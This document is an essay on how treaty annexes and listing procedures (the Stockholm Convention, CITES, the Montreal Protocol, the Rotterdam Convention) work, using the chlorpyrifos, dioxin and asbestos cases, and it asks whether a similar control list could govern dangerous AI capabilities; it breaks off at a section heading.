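# Treaty listing procedures as a model for controlling dangerous AI

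## What a treaty list is and how it changes what a treaty requires

A treaty list is an annex, appendix or schedule that names the things a treaty controls, such as chemicals, animal species or drugs. Member states can change the list through a listing procedure, without renegotiating the treaty. The procedure is a fixed set of steps for proposing an entry, reviewing it, deciding on it and making it binding. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, counts the whaling convention of 1946 among the first treaties to use this approach. The convention put its detailed rules in a schedule that a qualified majority of members could amend. Drafters used the approach again in the 1970s for wildlife trade and for dumping waste at sea, and later for chemical weapons and industrial chemicals.

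People who write about AI governance are interested in such lists because nobody can say with much confidence which AI systems or training methods a treaty should restrict five years from now. Whether a list would help depends on how it changes a treaty's duties, and that depends on a distinction international lawyers draw between two kinds of duty.

### Procedural and substantive obligations

A procedural obligation is a duty to follow a process, such as reporting, consulting or assessing, without a required outcome. A substantive obligation is a duty to reach or avoid a particular result. International lawyer Jutta Brunnée's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* gives the duty to prevent serious cross-border environmental harm as a substantive example. Its procedural examples include warning a neighbouring state about a project and assessing the project's environmental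 impact.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice ruled on both procedural and substantive obligations. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and a 1975 treaty between them required it to inform a joint river commission beforehand. The Court found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural obligations by issuing the first permits without telling the commission and letting construction start before the negotiating period ended. Uruguay had, in the Court's words, "disregarded the whole of the co-operation mechanism". But the Court found by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations, which included preventing pollution, because Argentina could not show that discharges from the working mill had harmed the river. Argentina's only remedy for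 the procedural breach was the ruling itself, as the Court refused to order the mill dismantled.

The distinction is less clear than the case suggests. Brunnée points out that the duty to prevent harm is a duty to take diligent care, which includes assessing a project, so skipping the assessment might breach both duties. Judges on the Court disagreed about this in a later dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, and one wrote that she did not find the distinction useful. The problem mostly doesn't arise with treaty lists, because a duty to end production of a chemical is much more specific than a duty to take care not to harm a neighbour, and is clearly different from a duty to consult.

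### The parts of a listing procedure

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (2001) has one of the most complete listing procedures of any treaty. It covers chemicals that resist breakdown, build up in living things and travel far from their source. Annex A lists chemicals that members must eliminate, Annex B lists those they must restrict, and Annex C lists those that arise as unwanted by-products.

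Adding an entry to the list starts with a nomination, which is a formal proposal. Only a party to the treaty, meaning a member state or a bloc such as the European Union, can make one. Companies and campaign groups can attend meetings as observers and submit data, but they need a government to nominate any chemical they want listed.

The listing criteria are in separate annexes. Annex D sets the screening test, Annex E lists what goes into a full risk profile, and Annex F covers social and economic considerations. The parties can change these annexes only by consensus, and no party can opt out of a change. This makes the test for listing much harder to amend than the list itself. That looks deliberate, since a majority that could rewrite the test could list whatever it liked.

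A review committee then judges the nomination. Its members are experts in chemical assessment or management. Governments designate them, and the conference of the parties (the meeting of all member states) appoints them with an eye to geographical balance. The secretariat's outline, the Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate*, divides the whole route from nomination to decision into five steps, and three of the five belong to this committee:

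- It screens the nomination against Annex D.
- If the chemical passes, it writes a risk profile and decides whether the likely harm is serious enough to warrant global action. A lack of full scientific certainty is not a ground for stopping.
- It then evaluates possible control measures, including their social and economic effects, and recommends for or against listing.

The committee aims for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot agree. If it sets a nomination aside, the nominating state may resubmit it. If the committee sets it aside again, the state may take the matter to the conference, which can order the review to continue. The listing article does not restrict the chemical in the meantime. Lawyers call a restriction that applies during review an interim control.

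The conference of the parties decides whether to adopt an entry, and must take account of the committee's advice but need not follow it. The parties have to try for consensus first. If they fail, three-fourths of the parties present and voting can adopt the entry, and abstentions do not count. The threshold is lower in the wildlife trade treaty known as CITES. Under the *CITES Convention (1973, as amended)*, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can amend the two main appendices, provided the secretariat received the proposal at least 150 days before the meeting.

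An opt-out is a state's right to refuse a new entry within a set period. Under the Stockholm Convention, a party has one year to do this. When it joins, it can also declare that no new entry will apply to it until it ratifies that entry, which turns the opt-out into an opt-in. The consequences of refusing are mild. The state counts as a non-member for trade in the listed chemical, and members may sell it the chemical, if at all, only with a yearly certificate in which it promises, among other things, to minimise releases.

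Exemptions are narrower and keep a named use of a listed chemical lawful, usually for a limited time. When the conference listed the flame retardant decabromodiphenyl ether, it allowed exemptions for certain vehicle parts and for aircraft designs already in the approval process. A public register records which countries claim which exemptions. A registration normally lapses five years after the treaty takes effect for that chemical, and the conference may extend it by up to five years. The ban does not cover small quantities for laboratory research.

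The decision takes effect one year after the depositary (the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records) notifies members of it. CITES is quicker, with entries becoming binding 90 days after the meeting on every party that has not entered a reservation. The *Amendments to Appendices I and II to the Convention on International Trade* (1994) follow this rule.

The last part is removal, or decontrol. The Stockholm Convention has no separate procedure for it, so taking a chemical off the list would require amending the annex, by the same majority as adding one. This favours tighter controls, because exemptions expire unless they are renewed, while a listed chemical stays listed until enough parties vote to remove it.

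### Why drafters separate the list from the text

Adopting a change to the same convention's main text takes the same three-fourths vote, but three-fourths of the parties must then ratify the change through their own domestic processes, and even then it binds only those that have accepted it. Ratification is slow. Gehring notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took about seven years from adoption to entry into force. Under the annex procedure, by contrast, a state that does nothing has accepted the new entry.

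Gehring explains the split by noting that environmental problems change with technology and the economy, and that states often write the early rules before the science is clear. He borrows the economic term "incomplete contract" for an agreement that deliberately leaves some matters for later decision. Some early conservation treaties, including a 1940 convention on nature protection in the Americas, instead tried to settle everything at the founding conference. Because they had no procedure for updates, they became known as "sleeping treaties".

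States give up some control over their own consent under an annex procedure. Ratification requires each government to act before it takes on a duty, whereas Gehring observes that under an annex procedure, an indifferent or inactive state acquires the duty through a collective decision. Lawyers can call that silence implicit consent, but he thinks the label serves more to protect the principle of sovereignty than to describe what happens. This presumably affects small governments most, because a couple of officials may be following a dozen treaties and could easily miss a one-year deadline.

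The review committee also takes some control away from governments, though less visibly. Formally, it only advises. But once a shared assessment has established that substitutes for a chemical exist, no government can credibly defend the chemical by claiming that there are none. It has to go along or openly defend its own industry. Gehring thinks the purpose of such bodies is to move part of the decision from bargaining to argument about evidence. A state that expects the evidence to undercut its position will view that shift less favorably.

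By his account, annexes that were technical in name turned out to carry highly political decisions, and these drawbacks led drafters after the early 1970s to keep the quick procedure mostly for real technicalities. They put new substantive obligations into protocols, which are separate treaties that each state must ratify. The Stockholm Convention is an exception to that trend, since its annexes contain outright bans. States may have accepted this because they could declare in advance that no new entry would apply to them unless they ratified it.

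### Extending a ban and creating the first one

In the treaties with the best-known lists, the main text sets the obligation and the list specifies what it covers. Adding an entry extends an existing prohibition to one more item, but does not turn a procedural treaty into a substantive one. Article 3 of the Stockholm Convention has required each party to eliminate the production and use of the chemicals in Annex A since the beginning, when the treaty's annexes covered twelve chemicals. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora likewise forbids members to allow trade in listed species except on the treaty's terms.

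The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons by purpose, so a toxic chemical that a state stockpiles as a weapon is unlawful whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists, called schedules. The schedules mainly determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. Adding a chemical to them therefore creates mostly procedural obligations and doesn't widen the ban.

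The claim is more accurate for lists that have tiers. The 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea prohibited some wastes and allowed others under permit, with annexes assigning wastes to each group. Members later amended those annexes to phase out the dumping of industrial and radioactive waste. For waste that had needed only a permit, changing the list was enough to turn a licensing rule into a ban. But the treaty had included both tiers since 1972, so members were choosing between duties they had already accepted.

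Some treaties began with no bans. The 1979 convention on long-range air pollution, the 1985 ozone convention and the 1992 climate convention all started with duties to cooperate and exchange information, because the negotiators could not agree on cuts. The first binding limits under each convention came from a later protocol, not from a list.

Members of the Basel Convention of 1989, on shipments of hazardous waste, tried to change its requirements without a formal amendment. The convention originally allowed exports if the importing country consented in advance. In 1994 the conference of the parties decided to prohibit exports from the rich countries of the OECD to countries outside it. Some members objected that a conference decision could not change their substantive obligations. The conference adopted a formal amendment the following year, but it did not take effect until December 2019.

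The text of the Stockholm Convention rules out a similar shortcut. Members may use the quick procedure to create new annexes only on procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters. If the treaty had begun without Annex A, they could not have added it that way.

### The proposal for AI

An AI treaty on this model would start with reporting and evaluation and add restrictions later. States would commit to reporting large training runs, testing models for dangerous abilities and sharing the results. The treaty would also contain a control list and a procedure for amending it. As evidence came in, members could list particular capabilities or training methods, and narrow or delete mistaken entries, so they would not have to get the rules right at the start. By contrast, a limit in the main text, such as one on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a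 model), might be aimed at the wrong systems by the time enough states had ratified it, and correcting it would require another round of ratification. Some draft AI treaties already include such lists.

Under the plan, a list would create a treaty's first ban, which none of the lists above has done. Drafters could get around this by writing the ban into the treaty at the start, so that no party shall permit the systems named in Annex A, and leaving Annex A empty. They could also copy the London Convention and set up a reporting tier and a prohibition tier, with every entry starting in the reporting tier. Either way, governments would be accepting a substantive obligation at signature without knowing what it will cover, which will concern their lawyers. An opt-out would reassure them. But the state building the system in question has the strongest motive to opt out, and a ban that leaves out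 that state may not achieve much.

There is also an ongoing dispute about whether treaties that start with loose duties ever become stricter. Gehring cites critics who doubt it, including one who calls the method of adopting a general convention and adding protocols later fundamentally flawed. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the lawyers Villalobos and Maas examine that method for AI and conclude that a framework convention, whose loose initial duties gain detail through later protocols, may be the most workable option. They also warn that it could prove as ineffective as many earlier ones if it contains only loose duties. They favour a hybrid with a wide scope and some specific obligations from the outset on issues where states already converge. For a control list, this would mean having at least one entry in Annex A on the day of signature.

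## How the Stockholm Convention listed the pesticide chlorpyrifos

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that farmers have used since the 1960s on crops from cotton to wheat. It kills insects by disrupting their nervous systems, and it can damage the human nervous system too. The European Union nominated it for listing under the Stockholm Convention in 2021. Chlorpyrifos is borderline on some of the treaty's numerical tests, and the review committee held it back for a year. Governments attached 22 exemptions to the ban, and the listing takes effect on 16 December 2026.

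### Nomination and screening

The EU had stopped approving chlorpyrifos for its own farms in 2020, so a worldwide ban would place no new burden on European farmers. India had more at stake. Its pesticide manufacturers' association led the opposition with the government's support, according to AgriBusiness Global's *India*.

Under Article 8, the treaty's listing article, the review committee first screens a nomination against Annex D. A chemical has to satisfy the annex on four properties, three of which have numerical thresholds:

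| Property | Numerical test | Other ways to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Other evidence that the chemical lasts long enough to cause concern |
| Bioaccumulation | Bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High build-up in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from wildlife |
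| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, for a chemical that travels mainly by air | Worrying levels measured far from any source, or monitoring data that show transport by air, water or migratory species |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that point to it |

A half-life is the time in which half of a substance breaks down. The bioconcentration factor is the substance's concentration in an animal, such as a fish, divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. Log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. A value of 5 means a ratio of 100,000 to one.

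Chlorpyrifos is a marginal candidate on these numbers. Its log Kow is close to 5, but most measured bioconcentration factors in fish are well below 5,000. It usually breaks down in farm soil within weeks or months, although it can last for years where builders have treated the ground heavily against termites. Its half-life in air is only hours, far below the two-day threshold. But researchers have found it in Arctic air, ice and seawater, and it is highly toxic to aquatic life. The case for listing therefore had to rest largely on the right-hand column of the table. Article 8 allows this because it requires the committee to apply the criteria flexibly and weigh all the information together, so a chemical can pass even if it misses one of the thresholds.

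The committee agreed in January 2022 that chlorpyrifos met the criteria, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). The Bulletin is a reporting service that records who said what at UN environmental talks.

### The risk profile and the review of control measures

At screening, members look mostly at a chemical's properties. Under Annex E, they then examine factors such as how much of it industry produces and releases, where monitoring has found it, and how much people and wildlife take in. They must decide whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause harm serious enough to warrant global action. Damage near sprayed fields is not enough, because national governments can deal with that themselves.

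The treaty's rule about incomplete scientific certainty applies at this stage, once the committee judges that harm is likely. Article 8 also requires the conference of the parties to decide in a precautionary manner when it considers the committee's recommendation. But the treaty sets no numerical thresholds for "likely" and "serious", though it does for most of the screening test. A member who wants more studies can therefore accept the precautionary rule and still hold that the evidence does not meet it.

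When the Stockholm Convention's review committee considered the draft risk profile for chlorpyrifos in September 2022, some members questioned how severe the pesticide's adverse effects were, and the committee put off its decision. It adopted the profile in October 2023. The treaty did not restrict chlorpyrifos in the meantime.

Annex F covers the next stage, the risk management evaluation. The committee has already decided that the chemical is dangerous, and now considers what governments could do about it. Members examine whether a ban would work and what it would cost, whether substitutes are available and affordable, and how to dispose of old stocks. They also collect evidence about uses that have no good substitute, and can recommend exemptions for them.

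The committee also recommends which annex to list the chemical in. Exemptions from an Annex A ban normally expire, whereas Annex B also allows "acceptable purposes" with no fixed end date, such as spraying DDT against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Annex C covers by-products, which are produced unintentionally, so members must reduce their release and, where feasible, eliminate it, for example by requiring the best available techniques at new incinerators.

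In September 2024 the committee recommended chlorpyrifos for Annex A. It proposed seven exempted uses.

### How seven exemptions became 22

The conference met in Geneva from 28 April to 9 May 2025. A smaller negotiating group had drafted a text by 30 April, the date on UNEP's *Draft decision SC-12/[--]: Listing of chlorpyrifos* (2025). The conference adopted the listing on 2 May, according to CIRS's *Chlorpyrifos and Long-Chain Perfluorocarboxylic Acids Added to POPs Control List*.

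By then the seven exemptions had become 22. Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025) criticized the addition of exemptions that the committee had not reviewed. The official text, the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), exempts use against pests on 18 crops, including rice, wheat, maize, soya, cotton and sugar cane. The soya exemption alone covers ten pests. The other four exemptions are for leaf-cutting ants, locusts, ticks on cattle, and borers and termites in the foundations of buildings.

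The exemptions appear to cover most of the market, but they help only the countries that register for them. They also last only the usual five years, according to COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*, a guide from an association that supports farm exporters. They will lapse in December 2031 unless the conference extends them. Until then, a government that wants to keep spraying its staple crops can probably do so lawfully.

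When the committee next met, in autumn 2025, participants disagreed about whether the conference had handled exemptions well. IPEN, an international network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, said that governments had added many exemptions "just in case". An observer from South Africa said the conference appeared to have undone the committee's work, and wanted countries to show that they had assessed several alternatives before they could get an exemption. Most members did not speak on the point, but Joswa Aoudou, the member from Cameroon, welcomed the conference's flexibility and said the committee had itself ignored some well-supported requests in 2024.

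Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, gave a more practical explanation. He said several countries had asked their industries how they used the chemicals only after the committee had finished, and sectors such as defence had supplied no information at all. If he is right, some of the late exemptions reflect real needs that were identified late, and others reflect bargaining. They are hard to tell apart because no expert body checked them. The register should give some indication, since an exemption that no country registers for was probably not needed.

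By the Bulletin's count, the conference has listed all 22 chemicals that the committee recommended. Governments that dislike a recommendation seem to have found it easier to ask for an exemption than to oppose the listing.

Countries can also request exemptions after a chemical is listed. The conference listed UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, in 2023. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that on 29 April 2025, two months after the listing took effect, Ethiopia proposed a new five-year exemption for the aerospace sector. The conference agreed to reopen the listing, and the new exemption covers water sealant tape and adhesives for aircraft, according to a South African Government notice. A member of the expert committee later asked whether the committee would discuss the exemption. The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, replied that the conference had given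 it no mandate to do so. In Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, Giulia Carlini argued that reopening a listing in this way damages the treaty's credibility.

Members of the Rotterdam Convention met in Geneva during the same two weeks. Under that treaty, exporters of listed chemicals need the importing country's consent. This procedural requirement is much milder than the Stockholm Convention's ban, which governments accepted with exemptions. Yet the Rotterdam members could not agree to list chlorpyrifos, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

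### When a listing binds, and whom

The UN Secretary-General notified the parties of the chlorpyrifos listing on 16 December 2025, seven months after the vote. Under Article 22, the listing takes effect one year after that notification, on 16 December 2026. ChemRadar's *Singapore Announces Full Ban on Three Persistent Pollutants* gives the same date. COLEAD gives 9 October 2026 and CIRS gives 1 January 2026, but the UN notice, which names chlorpyrifos, is dated 16 December 2025.

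States use Article 22's opt-out, and they can withdraw a refusal at any time. The three listings from 2023 took effect on 26 February 2025, and the United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025) names Ethiopia among the states that had refused one of them.

South Korea chose to opt in to new listings under Article 25, so each one binds it only from the ninetieth day after it ratifies that listing. On 29 April 2026 it accepted amendments adopted in 2023, which took effect there on 28 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *République de Corée : acceptation d’amendements à l’annexe A* (2026). That was 17 months later than for most members.

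A state can accept a listing by doing nothing, but it usually has to change its own law before the listing affects farmers or manufacturers. The EU, which had nominated chlorpyrifos, held a public consultation in late 2025, and the European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 30.6.2026* (2026) to add the pesticide to the European list.

### The brominated dioxins

Dioxins and furans are toxic by-products of burning and some industrial processes. The chlorinated kinds have been on the treaty's lists since 2001. In May 2024, Switzerland nominated the brominated kinds and those containing both bromine and chlorine for Annex C, according to the POPs Review Committee's *Draft risk profile*. These form, for example, when people burn waste in the open or recycle plastics that contain brominated flame retardants. The committee agreed that September that the group met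 the screening criteria. At its meeting in Rome a year later, members could not agree on the risk profile, which was the only one on the agenda.

The main difficulty was the size of the group. Up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible, and scientists have data on only some of them. Andreas Buser, the Swiss member who drafted the profile, said that variants with four to eight halogen atoms definitely met the persistence test. He was less confident about those with two or three, and thought those with one probably failed. For toxicity he relied on a method called read-across, which fills gaps in the data on one chemical with results from a similar, better-studied one. An Austrian observer defended this on the ground that the brominated and chlorinated kinds bind to the same receptor in the body. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, objected that it could introduce uncertainties. (A committee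 on AI systems would have this argument constantly, because each new model arrives with little test data of its own.)

Members also disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia asked the objectors for evidence that the criteria were not met. Xiao answered that those who wanted the chemicals to move forward had to prove their case. He said the evidence was too weak, though he did not deny that the chemicals travelled far or harmed people, citing the lack of cancer studies in humans and the need to rule out local sources. Amit Raj of India cited papers that called for more research, but Dawson ruled them out of the discussion because Raj had not put them in the draft or raised them in the working group.

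Some of the objections seem to me to belong elsewhere in the procedure.

Xiao argued that existing controls on chlorinated dioxins already capture the brominated ones, so separate monitoring would cost a lot and add little. That may well be true, but the committee had not yet reached the Annex F stage, when it considers costs and benefits. The doubts about scope were stronger. An American observer thought the evidence was sufficient for variants with four or more halogen atoms and suggested narrowing the nomination to those, which might have preserved most of it.

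Dawson proposed a compromise in which the committee would adopt the profile, collect more data and revise it if necessary. Fifteen members spoke in favour. Xiao and Raj wanted to defer, and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives had also objected to moving ahead. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 3 October 2025* (2025) described the day's question as how much data science needs to be "scientific" enough. The rules allow a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, and the committee had used majority votes to move the pesticide endosulfan through all three stages of review. Xiao opposed voting, and Dawson did not call a vote. He might not have won one, since thirty members attended and nearly half had not declared a position. Late on 3 October 2025 the committee deferred the decision and asked for more information on human health and on the link between long-range transport and harm.

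IPEN's *Chemical Review Panel Delays Action on Highly Toxic Substances* harshly criticizes the delay, arguing that decades of strong evidence show these chemicals to be as threatening as others that governments have already banned worldwide. At the meeting, IPEN had also reported finding them in food at levels that may take young children past the tolerable weekly intake. The treaty's own BRS Secretariat sounded closer to IPEN than to the objectors. Its *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* describes residues in human tissue worldwide and airborne transport as far as northern Finland.

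A one-year deferral can delay a listing by two years, because the conference normally meets every other spring. IISD, which publishes *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, pointed out that the deferral leaves the next conference with no new chemicals to consider. The Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* lists the revised profile on the agenda for the committee's meeting in Rome on 21–25 September 2026. Even if the committee adopted the profile there, it would need to prepare an Annex F evaluation, which it could finish in autumn 2027 at the earliest. That points to a listing in 2029, five years after Switzerland's nomination.

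The same agenda included first screenings of two brominated flame retardants. Norway nominated one of them, DBDPE. Mondaq's *Potential listing of flame retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention* explains that DBDPE's use has grown largely because it replaces a retardant that the conference listed in 2017.

### What listing has achieved

It is too early to measure any effect on chlorpyrifos. For chemicals listed earlier, members run a global monitoring plan that tracks levels in the environment and in people, including in air and human milk. Its surveys show that levels of long-banned substances such as DDT and PCBs have fallen in many countries. It is hard to tell how much of that decline is due to the treaty, because many governments had restricted both chemicals decades before it took effect in 2004, and with 186 parties, few countries remain outside it for comparison.

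PBDEs, a group of flame retardants, raise the same problem. Factories produced up to 1.5 million tonnes of them between 1970 and 2005. *Banned flame retardants still expose Europeans to toxic chemicals* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that a large international review found traces becoming less common in Europe's outdoor air and surface water. But Europe banned most of the hazardous PBDEs about twenty years ago, before the conference listed the first PBDE mixtures in 2009. The European decline is therefore much stronger evidence that bans work than that the treaty worked. The effect is also slow. *People Are Still Being Exposed to Chemicals Banned 2 Decades Ago* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that PBDEs still contaminate soils and sediments across Europe, and they also persist in food chains and indoors.

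Production figures are more encouraging for PFOS, a chemical used in fire-fighting foam and metal plating that the conference put in Annex B in 2009. A Chinese observer told the committee in 2025 that China had stopped producing it by December 2023. A scientific panel reported that Brazil, which had been buying it from China, imported none in 2023 or 2024. The exemptions for foam and plating were due to expire at the end of 2025, except that South Korea may keep using the foam until June 2030. Supply fell as the treaty's deadlines approached, though other pressures on the industry may have contributed.

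The clearest example of damage from an exemption again involves PBDEs. When the conference listed these flame retardants, it let members keep recycling plastics that contained them, and recycling carries the retardants into new products. The review found them in black food containers, among other things. The secretariat reports high levels of brominated dioxins in toys from 26 countries, and links their presence in consumer goods to recycled plastic. The committee recommended that the conference consider ending the exemption, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) records, after it had been in place for 15 years.

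Some newer exemptions will last about as long. Along with chlorpyrifos, the 2025 conference listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers add to plastics to make them flexible and to metalworking fluids. Several of their uses are exempt for longer than the usual five years. Factories may use them in metalworking fluids until 2036, and manufacturers may put them in replacement parts for cars, medical devices and aircraft until 2041.

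## Voting rules in the ozone treaties and the asbestos dispute

Under the Stockholm Convention, three-fourths of the parties can list a chemical and the rest can opt out. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances gives an outvoted state less protection, because a large enough majority can tighten the limits for everyone. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals protects dissenting states the most, because a single objection keeps a chemical off the list. Experts gave clear advice under both the Montreal Protocol and the Rotterdam Convention. Governments acted on the ozone advice within a few years, but they have argued about listing white asbestos for more than two decades.

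### How members tightened the ozone limits

The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly required countries to research the ozone layer and exchange information. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to freeze their consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and then halve it by the late 1990s.

Article 2, paragraph 9 of the Protocol lets members revise these figures through an adjustment. An adjustment can change the dates and amounts for a substance that the Protocol already controls. It can also change the substance's ozone-depleting potential, which is the weight members give it when adding up their totals. The secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting.

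The parties must try for consensus first. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt an adjustment. Under the 1987 rule, they also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, so the biggest users could together have blocked a change. The London Amendment of 1990, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced the consumption requirement with two majorities, one among developing countries and one among all the others. Either group can still block an adjustment, but a handful of states can no longer do so.

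An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. Under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it takes effect six months after the depositary notifies the parties, unless the decision sets a different date. A government that could not accept the new limit would have to withdraw from the Protocol. It would then struggle to buy the chemicals, because parties may not trade in them with non-parties.

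In London in 1990, members used this procedure to turn the planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out. They adopted the adjustments on 29 June, and the changes took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Two years later in Copenhagen, they brought the end date forward, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the new dates bound all parties.

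| Decision | In force | CFC consumption allowed, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | January 1989 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London adjustments, June 1990 | March 1991 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, none from 2000 |
| Copenhagen adjustments, November 1992 | September 1993 | 25% from 1994, none from 1996 |

These dates applied to developed countries. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years, and members could exempt essential uses such as asthma inhalers. No parliament had to ratify either change.

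Other adjustments were much smaller. In December 1995 members lowered a cap on HCFCs, a group of chemicals that had replaced some CFCs. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula for the cap. The new figure took effect on 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

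The evidence for these decisions comes from three expert panels, which cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Some of their members work in industry. Article 6 requires an assessment at least every four years. The panels report on the state of the ozone layer and on which uses have workable substitutes. Governments choose the limits; the panels do not propose them in the way that a Stockholm member nominates a chemical. The panels' first reports, in 1989, found that halving CFCs would not stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, and that industry could give up nearly all CFCs by 2000. A year later members chose 2000 as the end date, citing the assessments.

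### New substances and the Kigali Amendment

Members can add a substance only by amendment, not by adjustment. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the states that ratify it. The London meeting also adopted an amendment, which added the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. It took effect in August 1992, 17 months after the meeting's adjustments.

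The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers adopted to replace older chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed to cut them by 80 to 85% in stages, with most developed countries starting in 2019 and the last group of developing countries finishing in 2047. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, which it did in January 2019. But by November 2026, 22 of the Protocol's 198 parties had not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They include Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan.

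The need for ratification has not made Kigali ineffective. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Money from the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to switch, probably helped. The Fund has approved first-stage plans for 91 countries at a cost of $174.5 million.

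The Protocol therefore treats adding a substance as a bigger step than tightening the limit on one it already controls. The Stockholm Convention uses its quick procedure for new substances too. In an AI treaty on the Montreal model, members could quickly lower a limit on training compute that they had already accepted, but controls on a newly discovered dangerous capability would need ratification.

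### Chrysotile and the Rotterdam list

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers mix into cement for roofs and pipes. The World Health Organization recognises it as a carcinogen. Listing it in Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention would leave each importing country to decide whether to accept shipments, rather than ban it. Exporting countries would have to make sure their companies respected those decisions.

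The Rotterdam Convention's review committee also has an easier task than Stockholm's. It checks whether countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted the chemical and whether their decisions meet the treaty's criteria, but it does not carry out its own risk assessment. The chemical is listed only if the conference of the parties accepts the committee's recommendation by consensus. The listing then takes effect quickly, and no party can opt out. The conference listed the pesticide terbufos in May 2023, and the listing took effect for all parties on 22 October (UK government, 2024).

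An interim committee first recommended listing chrysotile in February 2002, along with four other forms of asbestos. In 2003, governments agreed to list the other four but postponed a decision on chrysotile, the only one that still had a large market. The permanent committee recommended listing it again in February 2005.

The conference took up that recommendation in October 2006. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 October 2006* (2006) describes several kinds of objection:

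- Ukraine, Kyrgyzstan, Iran, Peru, India and Russia wanted to wait for a full World Health Organization report and more data.
- Ukraine and Iran also wanted more information on substitutes.
- Canada, then a major exporter, said that the conference was a body for policy decisions and opposed listing "at this time".

The members nevertheless agreed that chrysotile met all the legal criteria. New Zealand suggested listing it but delaying the effect until members had dealt with the concerns, and this did not win consensus either. The committee had done its job, and no further finding from it could have resolved the dispute.

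The Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* records eight more conferences between 2008 and 2023 that considered the mineral without listing it. The objectors changed somewhat. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Canada's last chrysotile mines stopped production that year, and in 2012 its government said it would no longer oppose the listing. The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* names Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Zimbabwe, India and Vietnam as objectors. The Council of the EU (2023) reported that in 2023 Russia disputed the science, asked for an assessment of new data and proposed dropping chrysotile from the list of candidates.

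The latest conference, in May 2025, was the tenth to consider listing chrysotile asbestos. Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025), in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*, recorded 33 countries and the EU speaking in favour, including Iran, which had objected in 2006. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Kyrgyzstan, India, Laos and Belarus, which had just joined the treaty, cited chrysotile's importance to their economies. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. The conference put chrysotile on the agenda for its next meeting.

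The scientific objections to listing asbestos are weak, given the World Health Organization's position and what the members agreed in 2006. The economic objections are harder to judge, because even after a listing, exporters could still sell to any country that wanted to buy. A similar complaint from governments that oppose listing certain pesticides helps explain the worry. According to the Rotterdam Convention's (2025) draft conference report, Brazil argued that private certification schemes use Annex III to justify automatic bans. Other delegates cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affects pesticide prices or trade. Observers added that the main certifiers already classed the disputed pesticides as hazardous.

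For asbestos, the effect of listing on reputation may matter more than the paperwork. Solidar Suisse, a Swiss aid organisation, and some trade unions told the 2025 conference that the industry uses the failure to list chrysotile as evidence that it can be used safely. If they are right, producers have reason to resist even a light procedural duty.

### Attempts to allow a vote

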